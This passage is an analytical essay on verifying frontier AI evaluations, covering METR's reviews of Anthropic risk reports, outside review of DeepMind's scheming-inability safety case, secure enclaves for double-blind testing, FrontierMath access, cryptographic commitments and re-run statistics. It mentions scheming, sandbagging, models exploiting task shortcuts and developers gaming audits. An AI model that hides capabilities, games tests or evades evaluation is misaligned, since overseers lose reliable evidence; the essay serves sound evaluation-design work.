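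METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covers another Anthropic report. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up only with them. According to the review, one of the five never directly answered the question, which METR learned only by corresponding with Anthropic. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it read only summaries of them. Even without pressure, following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can only make the survey result show less risk.

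METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review. In it, METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

The two autumn reviews differed mostly in how much information the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive private data. METR agreed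 that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anchoring is probably most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Yet the process appendices to METR's first three reviews don't mention METR recording its own estimate of the risk before reading Anthropic's.

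### Six reviewers and a published safety case

Google DeepMind also went first when it published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It claimed that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one.

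*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week, examined the safety case over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns before discussing them. They then developed their own risk pathways. In one, staff rely so heavily on AI that the company's safeguards weaken, and a later model exploits the gaps.

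They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify deployment:

- DeepMind's tests had not ruled out sandbagging, and covered only a narrow range of situations.
- DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what that oversight consisted of.
- Tests of a product can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation and processes behind it.

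Some of the concerns were new and central to the argument. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and to a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail, but not how often a saboteur would get past them.

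The reviewers did not fully follow their own advice to judge first and read afterwards, since they report having read DeepMind's case before they mapped their pathways. DeepMind's framing may have influenced their mapping, and nobody can tell which concerns they would have raised without it.

As of November 2026, no developer and evaluator are publicly known to have exchanged sealed claims about a model before testing it. Anthropic has published hashes for software flaws, but these are commitments by one side only.

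### Sealing first and talking afterwards

The DeepMind reviewers also give good reasons for the two sides to talk. Because they could not easily ask questions, they had to supply their own definition of severe harm, their own model of the system and their own analysis of how critical it was. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time. A single simultaneous exchange would have left them with the same gaps. METR's correspondence revealed the unanswered survey question and the pressure on the chain of thought, and a single exchange of documents would have revealed neither.

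But dialogue also recreates the problem of the ten pathways. METR's draft review gives Anthropic a list of weak points, and Anthropic repairs some of them, but the points METR didn't raise may be just as weak. When Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in one set of experiments, on covertly completing suspicious tasks, METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others. A reader who saw only a corrected report would have no reason to make that adjustment.

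METR has gradually made the original objections easier for readers to see. It gave the number of objections in a footnote in 2025, wrote up the original review separately in March 2026, and told readers in May to prefer the original review.

The staged order would also lock in the evaluator's first thoughts. Before sealing anything, the two sides would share a plain description of the system, because an evaluator can't list risks for a model it knows nothing about. The DeepMind reviewers, for instance, could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The developer would then seal its safety case, with a note on the parts it considers weakest. The evaluator would seal its own list of pathways, its estimate of the remaining risk and its random draw of what to probe. A third party would release both, except for the hidden test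 tasks.

If evaluators seal a list of concerns before reading the developer's case, a pathway on their list that the case omits is a real gap, and a weakness that both sides identified independently deserves early attention. If evaluators also recorded which sealed concerns they dropped after reading the case, they would begin to supply the missing evidence on anchoring.

Next, each side answers the other in writing by a set date, and they draw up a joint statement like the one English experts write. The developer may revise its case, but the evaluator assesses the original and the revision separately. A revised case also needs new probes. If the evaluator found one weak pathway among its first four and the developer fixed it, the other weak one is still among the six unprobed pathways, and probing four of those would find it with probability 2/3.

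METR's documented reviews took three to ten weeks, and the DeepMind review took three months for a single round. Claude Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks when METR finished its review in March, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those uneventful weeks. A staged exchange meant to inform a release therefore has to start well before it. The evaluator can write and seal its list of pathways while the developer is still training the model.

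## Running tests whose content stays hidden from the developer

A sealed list of tasks stops the evaluator from swapping them later, but the evaluator still has to give the model all 200. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so testing it can reveal the tasks to the developer.

### What a developer's interface reveals

Evaluators usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets outside software send the model text and receive its answers. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. After a single run, the developer could have the text of all 200 tasks and every attempt its model made. The developer wouldn't have the evaluator's solutions, but its staff could write their own.

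A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts or training on them, and a no-logging rule can require its servers to delete them after answering. Such terms deter deliberate misuse and let the evaluator sue if it discovers any. But the evaluator can't see inside the developer's servers, and prompts can leak by accident. For example, an engineer might turn on logging to trace a fault, and a later training run might use the logs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging systems could both fail to prevent such accidents.

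The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers. With an open model, it can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers of closed models rarely share theirs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project supported by Google, lists model theft and accidental exposure among seven security risks of giving outsiders access. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

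*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this conflict with sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the developer. Similarly, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_D what the developer needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_D ∩ R_E is non-empty, and the problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_D is non-empty too. In the 200-task case, the weights are in P_D ∩ R_E and the tasks are in P_E ∩ R_D.

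Until recently, evaluators mostly managed the risk of developers seeing test content by choosing which items they were willing to expose. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has both a "semi-private" test set and a fully held-out one. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set because testing through the API could expose the items.

### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

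FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch had needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

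OpenAI could therefore run the test itself before anyone else checked the result. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25%. Epoch was still finalising a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions, so Epoch could test models against solutions no developer had.

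For the other problems, Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material in training, according to a reply from Epoch quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. As described, the agreement doesn't cover choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems.

The arrangement later became more complicated. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers from before a June 2026 revision. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the hardest problems.

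| Problems | Number | OpenAI had the statements | OpenAI had the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

The 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers are only partly protected, because a company could afford to have experts solve them all. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

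Epoch had to send the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems to OpenAI's models to test them, so those problems are less secure than they look. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how its staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. All 48 problem statements, including the 20 held-out ones, therefore reached OpenAI's servers, and after that only the solutions were certain to be secret. This does not show that OpenAI misused the problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on shared and held-out problems did not differ significantly, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI not to misuse them.

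### How a double-blind evaluation works

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a method for running an evaluation without the developer revealing its weights or the evaluator revealing its prompts. Both sides send them to a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a statement identifying the software it is running.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so even the machine's owner can't read the contents. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes.

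A signed hash is useful only to someone who knows what software should be running. Ideally, all of the software is open source, and anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical file with the same hash. The evaluator can then compare the chip's list with its own, or with one from a party it trusts. The evaluator also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

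The evaluation then goes as follows.

1. **Mock interface.** The developer provides a dummy model that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output as the real one. The evaluator writes and debugs its test code on the dummy, without exposing a real prompt.
2. **Launch.** One side rents the enclave from a cloud provider. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
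3. **Checking the signed statement.** Each side separately checks the chip's signature and the software hashes, and sends nothing secret unless they match.
4. **Encrypted upload.** The developer sends its weights and the evaluator its prompts through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. **Mutual approval of code.** Each side reads the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
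6. **Aggregate output.** The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results, such as the total score, to one side or both.
7. **Shutdown.** The two sides close the enclave, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

Step 5 is the hardest because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues' solution depends on most AI code consisting of calls to public libraries. The secret may be the order in which a developer runs common operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, rather than the operations themselves. A developer can black out parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

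The choice of output matters just as much. If the enclave returned full transcripts of the 200 tasks, the developer would see the content that the encryption was meant to hide. Returning only the number of solved tasks reveals very little about any of them.

### What the pilots tested

Trask and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google DeepMind model, with two evaluators. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

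For the AVERI test, the enclave was a virtual machine on Google's cloud with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and Intel's memory encryption. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, handled the uploads and approvals. AVERI's staff, as the evaluator, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. This meant that more than aggregate scores left the enclave, but the developer did not receive the answers.

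The pilots show that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into one enclave and could get a model to run there. Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so it is unclear whether the hidden prompts gave a different result from an ordinary test. Everyone who signed the report works for an organisation that took part.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they didn't measure it. They took the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

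In an earlier, much smaller pilot in 2024, OpenMined, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot tested whether the software worked, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't protect two organisations' proprietary material.

### What the evaluator still has to trust

In theory, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protection, unless the chip's secrets leak or the software has a flaw. In the Gemini pilots, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the statement about the software. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.

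Google also found it too difficult to rewrite all of its model-running code with public libraries. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or confine it to the approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

An evaluator that trusted Google to be honest but worried about accidents would still gain a lot from this setup, because its prompts would not pass through the ordinary servers where someone might log them. The setup would help less if the evaluator suspected Google of cheating. The evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud and to have an independent service check the signed statement, but it would still need to see the remaining code.

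The model is also a poor stand-in for the strongest systems. It is a lighter relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class". Hurel and colleagues' examples of frontier models from May 2026 include the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pilot used a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such processors just to hold its weights.

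Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that GPUs' confidential mode did not yet work across multiple chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support this. Trask and colleagues still describe large clusters as their next milestone.

The pilots used prompts that the model could answer in text, but the 200 cyber tasks would also need networked computers for the model to attack. The evaluator would have to put these computers inside the protected environment, and both sides would have more code to approve.

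Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would also help contain a very capable model, because the hash would no longer match if the model altered its own test software. But the enclave hashes software as it loads, so a change made in memory afterwards might not show up. An enclave also doesn't show whether the developer trained the model to underperform. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem, and note that it is hard to check for such training while keeping the training private.

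### Tying the score to one model

A developer could also submit one model for the test and release another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer has a reason to do this if the changes that improve a test result make the product less useful to customers. To prevent this, the developer can publish a commitment to its weights file before the evaluator reveals or runs any task. The enclave could then check the weights it receives against the commitment and include the result in its signed output. Trask and colleagues don't describe this step, but it would be a small addition.

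The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the test items. Luck and colleagues show why with an insurance company that wants to deny claims. An auditor gives the company a set of example claims and requires its model to judge them accurately. The company adds those claims to its training data with the correct answers, and surrounds each one with nearly identical claims labelled "deny". A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, learns from this data to judge the auditor's examples correctly and to deny almost everything else.

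The company commits to its model only now. It can truthfully prove that the committed model passed the audit and that it trained the model correctly on the data it declared. This kind of attack produced the misleading audit score described earlier. It also worked when the company knew only part of the audit data. By adding extra copies of the auditor's examples to the training data, the company could make the two sets look alike to standard statistical tests.

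Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography. Three were vulnerable to such attacks, and three more would be if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested. The cryptography worked as intended in all of them, but it only proved how the model treated the audit examples, not how it would treat the other people customers need to know about.

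The remedy, which Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove, changes the order:

- The developer commits to its model.
- The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test items and sends it to the developer.
- The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model reached the required score on those items without revealing anything else about the model.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and, to allow for chance, passes any model that scores up to t + δ on n items. The probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

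2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 items and δ = 0.02, this probability is below 0.001. The same formula works for the share of tasks a model solves, but 200 tasks are too few for it to be useful. To keep the probability below 0.001, δ would have to be about 0.14, so a pass would show only that the model solves less than 43% of such tasks. The exact binomial test in the preregistration gives a tighter limit but allows a 5% risk of error.

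This procedure also uses up the test. The developer sees the items once it has committed, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. That may be acceptable for insurance claims, which are plentiful, but not for 200 cyber tasks that experts wrote by hand. Committing to the weights and then testing in an enclave would fix the model in advance and keep the tasks secret for reuse.

Luck and colleagues ran their main experiments on decision trees, with only preliminary tests on neural networks. The reason for committing first applies to any model, but zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to produce for large ones. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) hoped that such proofs could one day certify a language model's test results, but said the tools were at an early stage.

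After release, the developer still has to show that customers are using the model it committed to. In the schemes Luck and colleagues describe, the developer attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every answer. This would take a lot of computation for a chatbot, which runs its whole network again for each word or part of a word. The developer could instead serve the model from enclaves that sign a hash of the weights they have loaded, and outsiders could check those signatures at random.

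Evaluators often want to test a different version of the model from the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators need a version without safety training to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities, because safety training makes the model refuse many of the tasks. The preregistration in the 200-task case specifies such a version. Its hash will never match the public model's, so the developer should commit to both versions and describe the training that differs between them. If the developer later adds training that could increase the model's cyber skills, the old score no longer supports the claim.

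### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman's hashmarks make the questions public but keep the answers secret. They are meant for subjects such as bioterrorism, where criminals could use the published answers of an ordinary benchmark as a reference.

Several experts each write questions, hash the correct answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. It keeps only the questions that enough experts answered with matching hashes, so it can check the answers' quality without seeing them. It then publishes the questions with the hashes. A developer can run its model on the questions privately, hash the model's answers, and count the matches.

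Hashes match only if the answers are identical, so each question needs a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess. The salt can't be secret, because anyone must be able to check a hashmark, so Bricman uses the question itself. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all questions, but they can still try many answers to a single question.

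He therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week. But an attacker with 100 cores could try them all in 100 minutes. An attacker with one core could find the right name just as quickly if a language model placed it among its first hundred guesses. Bricman acknowledges this weakness but says the aim is to make finding the answers require a lot of computation, not to make it impossible. He adds that a model that can narrow the search that far already contains some of the knowledge.

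Hashmarks offer little protection against tailoring. The developer has all the questions, can train on the subjects they cover, and can report whatever score it likes. For the 200 tasks, the evaluator could use long random strings as answers so that nobody could guess them, but the developer would still have the tasks. A hashmark is more useful when a developer honestly wants to know what its model can do on a subject where nobody should publish the solutions.

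### Whether the hidden items are any good

When outsiders can't see a test, few people can find its mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and people had been citing scores on them for about a year and a half.

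Such errors would favour the developer in the 200-task case. Suppose a third of the tasks are impossible because of setup mistakes, and the model solves 25. Its score is 12.5%, which supports the claim of less than 15%. But it has solved 25 of the 133 working tasks, or 18.8%.

Hidden items can also be easier than their authors think. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, but another mathematician might have recognized the shortcut if more of them had seen the problem.

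The evaluator can publish some sample items. Epoch has released twelve problems, ten from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4. Samples show readers what kind of test it is, but they are evidence of its quality only if the evaluator doesn't choose them. If a third of a large test is faulty, twelve items drawn at random will all be sound less than 1% of the time, but twelve chosen as good examples could easily all be sound. The evaluator could therefore draw the sample at random after the test and use its published hash tree to prove that the items came from the sealed set. It would then have to replace those items, since they would no longer be hidden.

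An outside expert could inspect the whole set under a confidentiality agreement, try to solve some of the tasks, and publish an opinion on whether they measure what the evaluator says they do. The expert must be free to work without the developer's consent. Epoch needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers for the problems OpenAI commissioned, so a company whose models are tested can decide who inspects the test. If the expert uses an AI model to look for errors, as Epoch did, it should be an open model running on the expert's own computers, because the inspection could otherwise leak the tasks to a developer.

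Finally, the evaluator can publish everything once it retires the test. Readers can then check the old tasks against the sealed list, find the faulty ones and recalculate the score. This comes too late to affect the original release decision, but an evaluator that knows others will eventually read its tasks has more reason to write them carefully. Some cyber tasks may be safe to publish once software makers have fixed the flaws those tasks rely on. Tests about biological weapons may never be safe to publish, so outside inspection is their main safeguard.

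## Re-running evaluations to check reported results

Developers also report scores from tests they wrote and ran themselves. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 24 of its own 200 cyber tasks, or 12%. It gives the evaluator the tasks and everything else needed to repeat the test, and in the evaluator's run the model solves 36, or 18%. The developer's score supports the claim of less than 15%, but the evaluator's score refutes it. Chance, a mistake on either side, a changed model or a dishonest report could each explain the gap, and the totals alone don't show which.

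### Three ways to run a test again

The evaluator can repeat the same tasks with the same settings, apply the same method to new tasks, or test the claim by another method.

| Check | What stays fixed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Tasks, settings and scoring | Misreported numbers, failed machines, a lucky run, mistakes in following the written procedure | Training on the tasks, faulty tasks, weak elicitation |
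| New tasks | Settings and scoring | A model or claim fitted to the original tasks | Weak elicitation, a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing |
| Another method | Only the claim | Weak elicitation, an unsuitable format, a test of the wrong skill | The cause of any disagreement, because so much has changed |

An exact repeat will reproduce any flaw in the test. Some coding benchmarks use bugs from public software projects, so a model may find the published fix in the project's history or online. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, restricted access to both and re-ran the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 9.1 points, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than one. These are a vendor's own measurements, but they include a 7.5-point drop for Cursor's own model.

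Re-running an evaluation with a different method can reveal a difference between models that an exact repeat would miss. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a virology test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when each question asked for a single answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

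Evaluators can't re-run everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they more commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible, but it could miss a developer that had fitted its model to the test, because that developer would probably report a result far from the threshold, such as 12 of 200 rather than 29. Evaluators should therefore spend part of their budget on re-running randomly chosen results.

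### What the evaluator needs

To repeat the 200 tasks, the evaluator needs more than the tasks themselves.

| Item | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Access to the exact version tested, for as long as the check lasts |
| Prompts | The full text, including any standing instructions |
| Tools | The agent software and its version, and the rules for internet access |
| Computing budget | Tokens, time and attempts per task, and the memory and processor limits of the machines |
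| Scorer version | The scoring code, or the judge model and its instructions |
| Transcripts | A record of every attempt, with the result for each task |
| Exclusions | Every task left out of the score, and the reason |

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how memory limits changed a benchmark score. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task whenever the agent exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six resource settings. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 percentage points over the strictest setting.

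Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. With more than that, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible with less, such as installing large software packages. An evaluator with small machines could therefore honestly report that a model is less capable than it is.

The computing budget can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber evaluation in which the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. In such cases, OpenAI recommends describing the score as performance under the budget tested, not as the limit of what the model can do.

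Transcripts let the evaluator check the scoring without running the model again. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the attempts and found that some of the successes exploited shortcuts. When METR stopped counting those, its estimate fell to about 6 hours, a correction nobody could have made from the totals alone.

Leaving out problems can move a benchmark score in either direction. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 300 of those 477, its reported score would be 62.9%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 60% to 64.6%.

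The developer should also say how it arrived at its final settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes, recommends that evaluators record what they changed in each round of refining a test, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends always using the same scoring when comparing models, but allows prompts to vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

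### Why honest runs give different scores

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer every time. In practice its answers can still vary, because differences in hardware, or in how a server groups requests, can slightly change the rounding in its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. An agent that picks a different token may then open a different file and end up with a different solution.

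*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. It tested three models, each with two sets of agent software and two temperatures. The gap between the best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

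Setting the temperature to zero can also lower a model's score. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. A developer that wanted to show that its model lacked a capability could choose zero, cite reproducibility as the reason, and report a score 11 percentage points lower.

Overall scores can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change. *WatchPoint* (2026), which studies web-development agents, includes two runs whose first attempts should have been identical. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) changed. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across five identical runs, but only 15 of the 32 test cases passed every time. One always failed, and the other 16 varied.

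The model may also have changed. Outsiders usually request a model by name, and the developer can put a new version, a stricter safety filter or a lower reasoning setting behind that name without announcing it. The evaluator's score then differs from the developer's even though both reported honestly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones replace it. It notes that some outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time for repeated runs. To detect changes, an evaluator could run a few fixed reference tasks every day, though these would reveal a large change but not a small one.

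### When 24 becomes 36

The simplest statistical test treats the two runs as separate samples. Together they contain 60 successes in 400 attempts, or 15%, so

z = (0.18 − 0.12) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 1.68

If the two set-ups had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). By the usual 5% standard, the evaluator hasn't shown that their true rates differ.

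But both runs used the same tasks, and the evaluator can compare them one by one. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Evaluator's run: solved | Evaluator's run: failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's run: solved** | 14 | 10 |
| **Developer's run: failed** | 22 | 154 |

The 168 tasks with the same result in both runs don't help to show which set-up gives higher scores. The other 32 do. If only chance separated the runs, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction. A standard paired test, McNemar's, compares the two counts:

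χ² = (22 − 10)² / (22 + 10) = 4.5

This gives p = 0.034, so the runs now differ by the 5% standard. However, this version of the test uses an approximation. The exact version calculates how often 32 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, and gives p = 0.0501. Both versions are textbook methods, so the developer could choose the exact one and call the gap chance, while the evaluator could choose the approximate one and call it real.

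The developer has to supply the result for each task, because the same totals can support very different conclusions. The exact test would give p = 0.0005 if 12 tasks had changed from failed to solved and none from solved to failed, but about 0.16 if no task had been solved in both runs.

A difference between the runs also doesn't show whether the developer's claim is true. The average of 24 and 36 is 30, exactly the score at which the claim fails under the earlier preregistration. To judge whether the model is below 15%, a reader needs a rule for combining the runs as well as a test for comparing them.

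The two sides should therefore fix the test, the rule for combining runs and a tolerance before either has a score. They can base the tolerance on how often a task's result changes between identical runs. If 12% of results change, about the rate in *WatchPoint*, and changes in both directions are equally likely, the gap between two totals has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.12), or 4.9 tasks. Honestly reported totals would then differ by more than ten tasks only about 3% of the time. With a tolerance of ten, the gap of 12 would trigger an investigation without a dispute over p-values. If each side ran all the tasks five times and they compared averages, the tolerance could fall to five.

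Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of their 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

The evaluator can start the investigation by scoring the developer's transcripts with its own copy of the scorer, which needs no new runs. It then checks the model version, and then the tools and machine limits, changing one thing at a time. Both sides can also run the 32 changed tasks several more times to find out which are simply unstable. These extra runs should help explain the gap but shouldn't replace any of the original scores.

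### Once both sides can run the test

When a developer gives an evaluator a working test, the evaluator has to take less on trust. The developer can still misreport its score, but the evaluator may notice by re-running the test. Publishing the test, as Google DeepMind did with some of its evaluations for scheming, lets anyone make the same check.

It also creates two problems. Any developer can train on published tasks, so the next model's score may mean little. And either side can keep running the test until it gets a result it likes. Selective reporting is a familiar problem with developers, but evaluators can do it too. Suppose the model's true rate is 12%, so the claim is true. If every attempt is an independent draw, a single run of 200 will reach 30 about 12% of the time. An evaluator who makes five runs and reports the highest would appear to refute the claim nearly half the time.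 The chance is lower when the runs repeat the same tasks.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs | Either side reporting only its favourite run | The log can't cover runs on the developer's own computers |
| One-time items | Training on tasks from an earlier round | Someone has to write a new test for every model |
| Parallel forms | A model fitted to one form passing unnoticed | The forms may differ in difficulty |
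| Release after the decision | Training on the tasks before the decision | Outsiders find errors too late to affect that decision |

Test items used only once give the strongest protection against training on the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, is building a programme on a similar principle. It will test models on data they haven't been exposed to, starting with models that handle both images and text. But expert-written cyber tasks are expensive, and using a completely new test each time makes it hard to compare one model with the next.

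Parallel forms let the developer have one set of tasks while the evaluator keeps another. To make them, the evaluator could write 400 tasks, sort them by type and expected difficulty, and randomly assign half of each group to form A and half to form B. The developer gets form A and can run it as many times as needed. The evaluator runs form B once. A much higher score on form A than on form B suggests that someone fitted the model to form A.

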